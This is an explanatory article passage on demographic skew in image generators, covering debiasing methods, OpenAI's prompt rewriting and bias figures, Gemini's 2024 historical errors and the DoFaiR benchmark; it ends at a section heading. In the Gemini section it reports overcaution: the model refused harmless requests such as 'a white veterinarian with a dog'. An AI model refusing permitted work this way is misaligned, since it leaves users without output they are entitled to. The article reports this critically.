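FairImagen improved gender balance by the equivalent of moving from a 92/8 split to 72/28, though its scores for prompt match and quality fell slightly. Naming the group in each prompt gave a more even mix and better image quality. Fu and colleagues treat that method as an upper bound because someone has to write a prompt for each image by hand. For occupations, the need to write prompts by hand is a weak objection, since OpenAI's software was already adding such words automatically in 2022.

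FairImagen did have an advantage with age. Naming young, middle-aged or elderly people raised the balance score only from 0.165 to 0.210, while FairImagen reached 0.412. The match to the prompt fell from 0.783 to 0.742. FairImagen also kept images of "a middle ages blacksmith" mostly male, while the added words produced some women.

ITI-GEN and FairQueue were developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a single CLIP text encoder, while Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders. Their low scores on Stable Diffusion 3 therefore don't refute their original results, but they do suggest that learned tokens don't transfer easily to a newer model.

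### Text Embedding Steering: correcting the embedding during generation

FairImagen changes the embedding once, before the first denoising step, while Text Embedding Steering keeps adjusting it during denoising. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) tested Text Embedding Steering mainly on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The software first makes a quick preview from each noise pattern and uses CLIP to rank the previews by how male or female they look. It then assigns half to each gender, with the more female-looking half becoming the women, so the gender mix isn't left to chance.

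During the real run, an early correction comes first. Then, from step 4 to step 19 of 40, the software repeatedly estimates what the finished picture would look like and has CLIP compare the estimate with "a male person" and "a female person". It changes the embedding to reduce

L = a·L_attr + b·L_prof + c·|Δe|²

L_attr is large when the picture looks like the wrong group, and L_prof is large when it no longer matches the original prompt. The last term penalizes large changes to the embedding, and a, b and c weight the three terms. The timing is a compromise, because the estimate is mostly noise in the first steps and the correction affects only details in the late ones.

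Across six occupations, with 100 images of each, the imbalance score fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. The labels came from FairFace rather than the CLIP model that steered the method, so the lower scores do not merely reflect optimization against CLIP. FID improved from 259 to 226 in the gender test and to 229 in the race test. The prompt-match score rose slightly in the gender test (from 29.90 to 30.08) and fell slightly in the race test (to 29.49), but this score is calculated with CLIP, and the method optimizes a very similar quantity.

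Quality looked worse with the wording "a photo of a [profession]". The gender imbalance still fell, from 0.73 to 0.19, but the FID rose from 275 to 304 and the prompt-match score dropped from 29.31 to 28.88. The size of this loss is uncertain because the baseline scores in that test are identical on every measure to those published for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original wording, which looks like a copying error.

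The computing cost is clearer. Each image took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2, and peak memory use rose from 3.6 to 9.9 gigabytes.

### What each method needs

| Method | Preparation | Access during generation | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI-GEN | Labelled images for each category | Prompt's token numbers | About 5 minutes of training per attribute |
| FairQueue | Same as ITI-GEN | Token numbers, denoising steps and attention weights | ITI-GEN's training |
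| FairImagen | Example prompts labelled by group | Finished embedding | One calculation in advance |
| Text Embedding Steering | Short descriptions of the groups | Embedding, unfinished picture and gradients through the network | Nearly 12 times as long per image |

Users of closed products such as DALL-E or Midjourney cannot use any of these methods, because they can only send words and receive a finished picture. A learned token has no spelling, so they cannot type it. They also cannot swap the prompt at step 10 or inspect an unfinished face. Fu and colleagues list methods like FairImagen as compatible with "black-box" models, but that holds only if the model accepts an embedding in place of text.

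The companies could use any of these methods on their own servers. A company that replaced its text encoder would have to recompute learned tokens and FairImagen's projection, which are specific to one encoder, but it could keep the same list of words.

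## OpenAI from DALL-E 3 to 2026: a language model rewrites the prompt

OpenAI kept adding demographic words to prompts after DALL-E 2, but in October 2023 it began using a language model to do this. DALL-E 2's software had inserted a phrase into the user's prompt. With DALL-E 3, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote a new prompt based on the user's request, and DALL-E 3 made the picture from that.

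### How GPT-4 filled in a vague request

Much of the detail GPT-4 added to prompts was unrelated to demographics. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it filled in "interesting details" to make images from vague requests more compelling. In *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024), Baum and Villasenor typed "generate a banana", and the language model turned it into two sentences about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. The same step enforced some of OpenAI's rules. It removed the names of public figures, so "Lebron James as a jockey" became "a professional basketball player as a jockey".

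Before launching DALL-E 3, OpenAI gave an early version to a small number of test users and found that the people in their images were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI changed the instructions ChatGPT followed when rewriting prompts so that it would describe a wider range of people. The rewriting was supposed to add attributes only where the prompt lacked them, leaving users' explicit choices unchanged.

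A language model can fit a demographic term into a sentence, which avoids the problem DALL-E 2 had when a prompt ended before giving a sign's text. One prompt in the system card describes a crowd of climate protesters "of various genders and descents". *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined many such prompts after the launch and found that they averaged 3.86 sentences and often specified gender, race, ethnicity and age, with terms such as "African", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic". Some also contained the word "traditional", which the original prompts did not.

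The drawback of having GPT-4 rewrite prompts is that nobody sets the odds of each gender or race directly, as OpenAI could when it added random words to DALL-E 2 prompts. GPT-4 writes whatever its instructions and training make likely, so OpenAI had to test whether the rewrites added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions.

### Why OpenAI launched a low-scoring version

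OpenAI compared ChatGPT's original instructions with the tuned ones. It also tried a second rewriting step, in which another language model revised the prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. This model was either GPT-4 or a version of the smaller GPT-3.5 trained for the task.

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second step | Second step by GPT-4 | Second step by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
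| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several sub-tasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI cautions that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Tuning the instructions raised the score by 3.2 points. Adding a second step to the untuned instructions raised it by more than 10 points, and the best combination raised it by 16.3.

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, with tuned instructions and no second step. This version achieved about a fifth of the available improvement. OpenAI cited latency, performance and user experience, and also wanted to limit complexity. A second step makes the user wait for another language model to finish before image generation begins.

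That is a defensible choice for a consumer product, although OpenAI did not publish how much delay the second step added. The scores also rate the wording of prompts, so a rewritten prompt that names a Black woman can count as a success even if DALL-E 3 then draws someone else. A score of 77.1 would therefore not have guaranteed a more even mix in the pictures.

### Over-grounding

OpenAI calls a prompt "grounded" when it specifies what should appear. "An orange cat dancing to calypso music" is more grounded than "a cat dancing to music". In early versions, OpenAI had trouble with over-grounding, which means adding details that the request didn't need.

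One rewritten prompt describes a palace of golden potatoes with tiny potato kings, then places among the potato citizens "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair" and, next to him, a young white woman with freckles. The rewriting had treated a scene without people as if it contained people whose ethnicity was unstated. OpenAI says that in other cases the rewriting gave human traits to non-human figures.

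Even a suitable term can change more than the person it describes. OpenAI compared two prompts for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one called him Japanese. The extra word changed his ethnicity and also the blurred scenery behind him. (In another of OpenAI's examples, the word "Asian" for a guitarist changed the violinist too.)

Over-grounding makes it harder to correct demographic skew by instruction alone. If the instructions make the language model add attributes more readily, it will miss fewer plain prompts about people but probably alter more prompts that needed no change. The combined scores in the table don't show how each version balanced these two errors.

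### "Ethnically ambiguous" labels in Bing images

Microsoft also offered DALL-E 3 through Bing Image Creator. In October 2023, users began posting pictures from it and other DALL-E 3 tools that contained the words "ethnically ambiguous", which nobody had asked for. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* dates the first posts to October 2, the day before OpenAI's system card. One came from a prompt for security-camera footage of the rapper Drake being chased by a bear. Another user reported that when a prompt asked for a cartoon with a caption but didn't give the text, Bing usually filled in the name of a race.

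The best-known picture appeared on November 26. Its maker had asked for a meme of people pointing swords at Homer Simpson, and the image contained the words "Ethinically Ambigaus". Know Your Meme's *Why Is AI Inserting The Phrase 'Ethnically Ambiguous' Into AI-Generated Images?* (2023) describes its Homer as Black.

Hidden wording in the prompts is the most likely explanation. Several people posted the same unusual phrase within days, often garbled the way image models garble text. In 2022, words added to DALL-E 2 prompts had also appeared on signs in its images. Some later posts could be jokes by users who typed the phrase themselves, especially after the Homer picture received 25,000 likes in a day, but this is less likely for the first posts.

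The posts don't show who wrote the phrase or how often the software added it. Know Your Meme marks its entry "Confirmed", but that is the site's status for a documented meme, and the entry cites no confirmation from either company. The prompts also came from different products, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4's rewriting is about ChatGPT, so the labels are weak evidence of what ChatGPT added. Microsoft has announced, in an undated notice to users of its image creator, that DALL-E 3 will be retired "in the coming weeks", so new tests may no longer be possible in Bing's successor.

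If the phrase was real, it was a strange choice because its wording is fixed and, taken literally, describes a face of unclear ethnicity every time. A batch of such faces would be less white than before but would not be a mix of recognizable groups.

### Groups and single people in 2024

Baum and Villasenor tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024, examining both the rewritten prompts and the images. For "a group of rich people", the language model's rewrite described "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion. Slightly fewer than half of the 20 images showed some variety of skin tones, and the images notably lacked people with Asian ancestry. When they asked only for "rich people", the typical rewritten prompt did not mention diversity, and the images showed little of it.

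The words "a group of" appeared to trigger the addition. That agrees with the system card, in which OpenAI said it chose to show more diverse groups when the user didn't specify who was in them.

Results were much worse for images of a single person. Baum and Villasenor made 20 images of "a successful person", and all 20 appeared to show a young white man. The rewritten prompts described tailored suits, luxury watches and city skylines, but none gave an ethnicity, gender or age. The language model had lengthened the prompt without including the attributes OpenAI had tuned it to add, so the image model produced its default. The suits and watches may even have strengthened that default, since ordinary details can shift the gender mix, as "with intense focus" did for scientists on Stable Diffusion.

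Twenty images from one prompt can't establish how often this happened, but they show that a long, detailed rewritten prompt can still be a plain prompt.

### The 2025 figures

In March 2025, OpenAI introduced image generation inside GPT-4o. The new system is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each piece of a picture from the pieces before it, whereas DALL-E 3 starts from noise. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the people the two systems produced from plain prompts. Some prompts were for individuals, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and others were for groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI repeated each prompt 20 times.

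| Prompts and attribute | Largest group, DALL-E 3 → GPT-4o | Entropy | Prompts that ever varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, gender | Men, 86% → 79% | 0.17 → 0.27 | 35% → 46% |
| Individuals, race | White, 90% → 67% | 0.13 → 0.36 | 52% → 85% |
| Individuals, skin tone | Light, 90% → 59% | 0.18 → 0.50 | 61% → 96% |
| Groups, gender | Men, 61% → 56% | 0.82 → 0.95 | 95% → 100% |
| Groups, race | White, 81% → 64% | 0.27 → 0.50 | 80% → 100% |
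| Groups, skin tone | Light, 88% → 62% | 0.26 → 0.61 | 89% → 100% |

(A prompt "varied" if its 20 images showed more than one gender, race or skin tone. Higher entropy means a more even mix.)

GPT-4o did better on every row, but its improvement on race was uneven. Among individuals, the share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%, the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%, and the share of Southeast Asian people was 0% in both systems. Neither system produced a measurable share of people in the darkest of OpenAI's four skin-tone categories.

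The gender figures for individuals look inconsistent at first. For a 79/21 split,

H = −(0.79 log 0.79 + 0.21 log 0.21) / log 2 ≈ 0.74

but OpenAI reports 0.27. The explanation is almost certainly that OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt separately and then averaged, whereas 0.74 describes all the images pooled together, which lets opposite skews cancel out.

A hypothetical set of 100 prompts reproduces all three figures if 39 always produce images of men, 15 always produce images of women, and the other 46 produce 86% men and 14% women. The pooled images are then 79% men, 46% of the prompts vary in gender, and the average entropy is 0.27. The real prompts may divide differently, but they can't be far from this general pattern, in which the gender shown depends mostly on which prompt the user typed.

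For 54% of the prompts, all 20 images showed the same gender, so the overall figure of 21% women isn't the chance that a user who asks GPT-4o for a doctor will get a woman. Some of those prompts might have produced both genders in a longer run, though this hardly matters to the user. A prompt that gives women 5% of the time would still give 20 men in a row in about 36% of tests.

DALL-E 3 has the same gap. Its 86/14 split would have a pooled entropy of 0.58, and the reported figure is 0.17.

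Race depended less on the prompt. If OpenAI scaled entropy for its seven racial categories, GPT-4o's pooled mix of individuals has an entropy of about 0.53, not far above the reported 0.36. The same prompt could produce people of different races fairly often, even though it usually produced the same gender. Groups were close to balanced on gender within single prompts as well: a 56/44 split has a pooled entropy of 0.99, and OpenAI reports 0.95. (A prompt for three people also gets three chances per image to vary, so 100% is easier to reach.)

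OpenAI did not explain how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from instructions or rewriting. Its stated plans were for training: it wanted to include more diverse examples in the later stages. It also wrote that the data doesn't imply a single "correct" balance, and that it eventually wanted plain prompts to give results closer to each user's own location. Those aims sit awkwardly with its plan to use entropy as a key measure of progress on gender, because entropy is highest at equal shares, whatever the location. (A separate test scored historical accuracy, at 97% for GPT-4o.)

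### Mostly women in 2023, mostly men in 2025

In 2023 OpenAI said the people DALL-E 3 generated were mostly female, but in 2025 it found that 86% of the people DALL-E 3 generated were men. The findings probably differ mainly because the requests were different.

The 2023 result came from pictures that test users chose to make. Many of those users may have asked for women outright, or for types of portrait the model associates with women. The 2025 test used plain prompts, including occupations, many of which lean male. OpenAI called the female majority a default and illustrated the skew with "A portrait of a veterinarian", but a count of users' pictures can't separate the model's defaults from what users asked for.

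Wording alone can produce a reversal this large. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested GPT Image 1.5, a later OpenAI model, with four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, generating 400 images from each.

| Prompt to GPT Image 1.5 (plus "photorealistic") | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 8.0% |
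| "a person" | 63.7% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 72.5% |

A study that used only "someone" would have concluded that the model favours women.

Results from outside studies of DALL-E also vary with the subject depicted. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* found 86.5% men and 94.5% white people in 400 DALL-E images of hospital executives, close to OpenAI's figures for individuals. But *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* found more women in DALL-E 3's images of critical-care doctors than in those from Midjourney 6.0 or Stable Diffusion 3.0.

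The systems also changed between the two dates. The test users had an early version of DALL-E 3, before OpenAI tuned the rewriting. Tuning alone is a poor explanation for the reversal, because an instruction to describe varied people should have moved a female majority towards balance, not past it to 86% men. OpenAI's 2023 counting method doesn't explain the reversal either, because counting a picture of several people only once per attribute would make a mixed group look more even but couldn't create a female majority. Without the 2023 prompts, nobody outside OpenAI can test how much each change contributed.

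### No representation figures in 2026

OpenAI's more recent system cards report no evaluation of representation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, covers harmful images, biological risks and watermarking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, includes a "hate" category, but this measures whether prompts designed to produce hateful images get past the safeguards, not who appears when someone asks for a doctor. OpenAI may still measure demographic skew internally, but the public can't tell whether the results have changed since March 2025.

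The April release added a "thinking mode" that could affect the demographics of the people in its images. In this mode, the system reasons about a basic prompt, can search the web, and can make several images from one prompt. If it plans the whole batch together, it could vary the people on purpose, which is difficult when each picture is made separately. OpenAI has published no test of whether it does.

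Balestri, an outside researcher, found that the people in GPT Image 1.5's images were 70.6% men and 96.9% white over all four prompts. Gender entropy is 0.87 when the prompts are pooled, but the average of the four prompts' separate values is only 0.57, so pooling hides skew here too. The race labels came from DeepFace, which makes more errors than FairFace, but a separate measurement of skin colour also put nearly 90% of the people in the two lightest of six categories. Balestri used Microsoft's Azure service, so the results may not reflect anything that ChatGPT adds to a prompt.

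*EmergencyBias* (2026) tested the same model on emergency scenes, with prompts that gave no demographics. The model's overall bias score was 24.6, where lower is better. Scores for the seven models tested ranged from 17.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to 37.1 for Qwen-Image-2512.

GPT Image 2's images of individuals were still more skewed than its images of groups. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, took 25 prompts from university course materials and generated ten images from each. Of the 134 images that showed one person, 125 (93%) showed a man, whereas about 74% of US computer science undergraduates are men. The nine images of women all came from prompts about user interfaces. Of the 134 people shown alone, 113 had light skin. In the group images, 240 of 460 people were men and 212 were women, and most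 groups included several skin tones.

So OpenAI's method for diversifying groups, whatever it is, still has much less effect on images of one person. The defaults also depend on the model, not only on the subject. For prompts about using AI, GPT Image 2's single-person images showed ten men, while those from Google's Imagen 4 showed ten women.

Users can add the missing instruction themselves, with mixed results. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) asked ChatGPT for pictures of 11 occupations in April 2026, each in a new chat. Seven showed men and nine showed white people. The article then repeated the requests with a fixed phrase telling ChatGPT to avoid stereotypes about gender, race, age and background. All 11 new pictures showed women. Nine of the women had similar short dark hair, and nine looked racially ambiguous.

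With one picture per prompt, the experiment can't give reliable percentages for any occupation. But 11 women in 11 pictures is unlikely to be due to chance, and it resembles Grok-2's switch from ten male CEOs to ten female ones. ChatGPT handled each request in a separate chat, so it could make each picture less stereotypical but had no record that it had already drawn much the same woman for the doctor, the nurse and the CEO.

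## Gemini in February 2024 and the cost in historical accuracy

The prompt "a doctor" leaves race and gender open, but varying them in images of the US Founding Fathers contradicts the historical record, because all of them were white men. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "demographic factuality" for agreement between the groups shown in an image of a real event and the groups that took part in it. In February 2024, Google's Gemini app made such visible errors of this kind that Google stopped it from generating images of people.

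### What users found

On Wednesday, February 21, social media users began posting images from Google's Gemini app that showed historical figures as the wrong race. Google had added image generation to the app, formerly called Bard, about three weeks earlier, using Imagen 2, its image model at the time. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that the app had shown the Founding Fathers, other colonial figures and the pope as people of colour. One user wrote that asking for more historical accuracy made the results less accurate. Another failed every time they tried to get a picture of a "Caucasian male". Critics including Elon Musk called the app "woke", a complaint that later appeared in US federal policy.

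People post failures more readily than successes, so these individual posts don't show how often Gemini got history wrong. But they led Google to announce on Thursday morning that it would pause Gemini's generation of images of people.

The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave a fuller explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, naming two faults. First, Google had tuned the app to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

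The first of the two faults can put a Black man among the Founding Fathers when the prompt doesn't mention race. The second can block a prompt that does mention it, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", which Raghavan gave as an example of a request Gemini should follow exactly. The user who couldn't get a picture of a white man may have run into either fault.

### Tuning or hidden words?

Google confirmed the aim of the tuning but not how it worked. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote that Google designed its image generation "to reflect our global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts, such as a request for a person walking a dog. Neither Krawczyk nor Raghavan mentioned hidden words in prompts.

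Many observers inferred that Gemini was adding demographic terms to prompts before passing them to Imagen 2. Wan and colleagues assume something similar when they attribute users' complaints about a commercial generator to "diversity interventions" that altered the facts.

The inference is plausible. OpenAI had already added such words to prompts in two products, and Gemini had a language model well placed to do the same. Sampling modifiers without an exception for historical subjects would also produce this kind of failure. If software picked one of seven racial groups with equal odds for each picture, and the pictures always matched, only one in 2,401 batches of four would show only white Founding Fathers.

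But Google could have produced the same pictures by training Imagen 2 on more varied examples, or by having software choose among finished images. The word "tuned" doesn't show which method Google used, because it can mean either extra training or edits to a language model's written instructions. Adding "Asian" to a prompt also wouldn't by itself explain why the app refused some requests.

### Google's image models since the pause

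Meta's image generator drew similar complaints within weeks. Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in late August 2024, at first for paying users, with a newer model, Imagen 3.

Google has published little since then about who appears in its images. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), specialist teams separate from the developers evaluated the model on representation, but the card contains no results. Google DeepMind's undated page for Nano Banana 2 also mentions evaluations of representation but gives no figures.

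Two other cards, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026), don't mention representation. Both list "historically accurate scenes" among the models' uses and factuality among their remaining weaknesses. Neither gives a score for whether historical scenes show the right people, so outsiders can't tell from the cards how far Google has fixed the first fault.

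### DoFaiR: 756 groups from real events

Wan and colleagues built a benchmark, DoFaiR (DemOgraphic FActualIty Representation), to measure the problem. They couldn't include Gemini because of the pause, so they tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0.

Each of its 756 entries names a historical event and a group of people who took part, such as soldiers or delegates. 600 of the entries also record the group's most common race and every race present, and the other 156 record the same for gender.

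Wan and colleagues built the benchmark mostly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. GPT-4o first generated a list of events from 1700 to 2024 in six parts of the world. Software then searched Wikipedia for passages about the participants, and GPT-4o filled in the labels from those passages, citing the supporting text. The researchers removed entries without evidence, kept one group per event, and balanced the collection across regions.

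The paper describes the entries as "meticulously fact-checked", but people checked only 130 of them. Two volunteers judged about 93% of the labels in that sample correct. If the sample is typical, roughly one label in 14 is wrong, so even a perfect image generator would lose points.

For each entry, Wan and colleagues asked the generator for "faces of the representative people" among the group, then repeated the request with each of two fixed phrases adapted from earlier experiments by Bianchi and Bansal. One was "from diverse racial groups". The other began "if all individuals can be a", followed by the participants' role and "irrespective of their skin color or races". For the gender entries, the phrases named gender instead. FairFace labelled every detected face.

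### Scoring one image

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of the signers of the US Declaration of Independence, who were all white, and it returns a picture with eight faces. The FairFace classifier labels five of them White, two Black and one East Asian.

The first measure is the share of FairFace's seven racial categories that the image correctly shows as either "most common" or "not most common". White is the most common race in both the image and the record, so all seven categories are correct and the score is 100%.

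The second measure concerns which races are present:

accuracy = (races correctly present + races correctly absent) / 7

White is correctly present, and Indian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino are correctly absent. Black and East Asian are present but shouldn't be, so five of the seven groups are correct, an accuracy of 71%.

The diversity measure compares the number of races in the picture with the number in the record:

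divergence = (races in the image − races in the record) / 7

Here the value is (3 − 1)/7, or +29%. A positive value means the picture shows more groups than took part, and 0 means it shows the right number of groups, though not necessarily the right ones.

| Faces in the picture of the signers | Most common race | Races present | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight White | 100% | 100% | 0 |
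| Five White, two Black, one East Asian | 100% | 71% | +29% |
| Eight Black | 71% | 71% | 0 |

The last row shows how lenient these scores are. A picture in which every signer has the wrong race still gets 71% on both accuracy measures, because it correctly leaves out five of the seven races. Tossing a coin for each race would average 50% on the second measure. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that 65% of the pictures are right.

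### What the fixed phrases did

Both phrases made DALL-E 3's historical pictures more varied and less accurate. The two scores together also show what kind of mistake the phrases caused. For an average picture,

races wrongly shown + races wrongly missing = 7 × (1 − accuracy)

races wrongly shown − races wrongly missing = 7 × divergence

Solving these two equations gives the last two columns of the table.

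| Prompt to DALL-E 3 | Accuracy on races present | Diversity divergence | Races wrongly shown | Races wrongly missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and group only | 64.9% | +19.0% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Plus "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | +28.4% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Plus "if all individuals can be…" | 56.4% | +31.0% | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Each phrase raised the average number of races wrongly shown per picture by roughly two thirds of a race, and the number correctly shown by only about a tenth of a race or less. Most of the extra diversity was therefore historically false, as one would expect from a phrase that contains no information about the event.

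Stable Diffusion's accuracy on race fell less, from 63.7% to 58.6% with the first phrase and 60.8% with the second.

The results for gender are more mixed. When Wan and colleagues added the "if all individuals" phrase, DALL-E 3's accuracy on which genders were present fell from 78.4% to 69.7%. The same algebra, with 2 in place of 7, gives the share of pictures with each kind of mistake. Pictures showing a gender that hadn't taken part rose from about 27% to 51%, but pictures leaving out a gender that had taken part fell from about 16% to 9%. So the phrase did put some people back into history, at the cost of adding many more who weren't there. (The other phrase's gender scores for DALL-E 3 are identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.)

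Wan and colleagues' headline figure is that the phrases increased the divergence from real diversity levels by 181.66% on average. This matches the average of four relative increases for DALL-E 3, 50% and 63% for race and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases are so large mainly because the starting value was only 5.2 points. One of them also comes from the suspect row. The change in accuracy is a better guide to the size of the problem.

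### Low accuracy before anyone adds a phrase

Accuracy was also poor in the table's first row, where prompts had no added phrase. The average DALL-E 3 picture showed almost two races that the record didn't include.

Hidden rewriting may have contributed. OpenAI's API automatically rewrote DALL-E 3 prompts, so it may have added demographic terms to the "plain" requests. That can't be the main reason, though, because Stable Diffusion has no such step and scored slightly lower. The wording of the request may have pushed both models towards variety, since "representative people" can mean either typical participants or a representative mix.

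Classifier error probably also explains part of the low score, because one mislabelled face is enough to add a race to a picture. If FairFace is right about race 95.7% of the time, as Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found for clear faces, a picture of ten white people has a 36% chance of containing at least one wrong label. The average is 0.43 wrong labels per picture, well below the 1.9 races wrongly shown. But faces in historical scenes can be small, painted or half hidden under a hat. If FairFace were right only 85% of the time, ten faces would produce an average of 1.5 wrong labels, so the absolute scores could be far too low.

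The fall in accuracy is more trustworthy, because the same classifier labelled the pictures with and without the phrases. Classifier error could still exaggerate the fall if the phrases led DALL-E 3 to draw more people, since each extra face could be mislabelled. One phrase contains the words "if all individuals can be", which might have this effect, as they did on Stable Diffusion 1.4. But accuracy fell by almost the same amount with the other phrase, which doesn't contain those words.

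The measure also penalizes some reasonable pictures, because a mixed group is hard to represent fairly in a single image, whatever the prompt. If a small minority of an army belonged to another race, a picture of ten typical soldiers might well include none of them, yet DoFaiR counts the missing race as an error.

### Giving the model the facts

Wan and colleagues then tried to correct the fixed phrase's effect without removing it. In their method, a language model first lists which races or genders took part in the event, then adds this information to the DALL-E 3 prompt alongside the request for diversity. One version uses the language model's own knowledge, and the other uses retrieved Wikipedia passages. For comparison, they also told a language model simply to "think step by step" about the prompt.

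| Step added before DALL-E 3 | Accuracy with "from diverse racial groups" | Accuracy with "if all individuals can be…" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Facts from the language model's own knowledge | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

Only the retrieved facts beat the original 64.9% with both phrases. (They tested this only on DALL-E 3, because Stable Diffusion failed to produce meaningful pictures from the longer prompts.)

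The step-by-step version sometimes failed because the language model had no rule for putting historical fact ahead of the prompt's request for diversity. It could correctly conclude that only men had taken part in an event and then start planning how to change that in the image.

The improvement from retrieval is probably real, but the test favours it. Wan and colleagues used the same search process to find facts for the prompts and to create the benchmark's answers, and GPT-4o interpreted the passages both times. If Wikipedia was incomplete or GPT-4o misread it, the prompt and the answer could contain the same mistake, and the picture would score as correct. A fairer test would take its answers from historians or sources that the image system does not use.

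Even with retrieved facts, the average picture still showed about 1.6 races wrongly, by the same calculation as before. The abstract says the method improves factuality "while preserving diversity", which is true only in a limited sense, because the pictures showed fewer races than those from the original prompt with no diversity phrase. That is a success for historical scenes, but it means the facts largely cancelled the phrase's effect. Software that detected a historical prompt could leave the phrase out. Wan and colleagues didn't report a test of the retrieved facts without the phrase, so it's unclear from their results whether the phrase helped.

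The thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0, which can search the web, resembles the Wikipedia version, but OpenAI has not published any measurement of how it affects demographic factuality.

### OpenAI's test of unwanted changes

OpenAI has published results from a March 2025 test for this kind of mistake, which checked whether its image systems changed people's demographics when the prompt already implied them. Its two example prompts were "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". An automated grader found that people's attributes matched the expected ones 92% of the time for DALL-E 3 and 97% for GPT-4o.

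The gap between the 92% and DALL-E 3's 64.9% on DoFaiR may reflect differences in the tests' difficulty and scoring. OpenAI used only prompts for which the right answer is demographically uniform, and its examples are well known. DoFaiR includes obscure events and mixed groups, and a picture loses points for every wrong race. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts or the full list, so outsiders can't check whether the prompts were generally as easy as the examples.

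Because OpenAI's test uses racially uniform subjects, a generator that showed every historical group as uniform could also get a perfect score if it picked the right race each time. It would depict the Founding Fathers correctly but leave Black soldiers out of the Continental Army, although several thousand of them fought in it for American independence. DoFaiR would count that as an error. A developer who tuned a system only to pass OpenAI's test could fix the Gemini problem but introduce the opposite error of removing diversity that existed.

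OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o "saturates" the test, meaning the model has little room left to improve on it. A harder version would be useful, but OpenAI's 2026 system cards omit this test too.

### Telling "a doctor" from "a founding father"

Krawczyk and Raghavan both distinguished open-ended prompts from historical ones. To act on that distinction, software has to check the prompt before adding anything to it. If the prompt already names the attribute, the software should leave it alone. OpenAI's policy is to follow such a prompt even when the picture will be historically inaccurate, as when a user asks for a Black George Washington. If the prompt names no attribute, the software should vary the people freely only if the prompt doesn't refer to particular people, a real event, or a specific time and place.

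The second question is hard to answer from the prompt's wording. "A pope" has the same grammar as "a doctor", but every pope has been a man, while anyone can be a doctor. A list of forbidden words wouldn't be enough, because DoFaiR alone covers hundreds of events and nobody could list every group in history. The system needs knowledge about the subject, and the step-by-step experiment shows that known facts must also override the general instruction to diversify.

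Some historical prompts should produce limited demographic variety. For "a doctor in London in 1900", most of the people should be men, but a few women did practise medicine there. A sensible system would still sample a modifier, but would use doctors in that time and place as the reference distribution. For the Founding Fathers, that distribution is 100% white men, so the modifier introduces no error. Fiction needs different treatment, since a prompt for a modern musical about the Founding Fathers is about actors, who may be of any race.

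Even a good system would make some mistakes in public. Suppose 1% of prompts for people are historical and the software recognizes 95% of those (both figures are invented). Out of a million such prompts for people, 10,000 would be historical and 500 of those would wrongly get random attributes. Making the software quicker to treat a prompt as historical would reduce that number, but it would also switch off the modifier for more ordinary prompts and bring back the model's usual skew. Developers have an incentive to accept that tradeoff because anyone can spot a Founding Father of the wrong race in a single picture, but has to count across many pictures to detect a surplus of male doctors.

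## FairPro and WORLDVIEW: when the rewriting itself adds skew

OpenAI tuned GPT-4's rewriting to broaden the range of people in DALL-E 3's images, but a language model that rewrites prompts can also narrow that range. Language models have learned their own associations between jobs and people, which can reach the image through the details a model adds to a prompt or, where the model serves as the text encoder, through the embedding. Park and colleagues measured the effect on gender, ethnicity, age and body type in open image generators. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues studied national culture in commercial generators in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026).

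### COMPBIAS: the same jobs at four levels of detail

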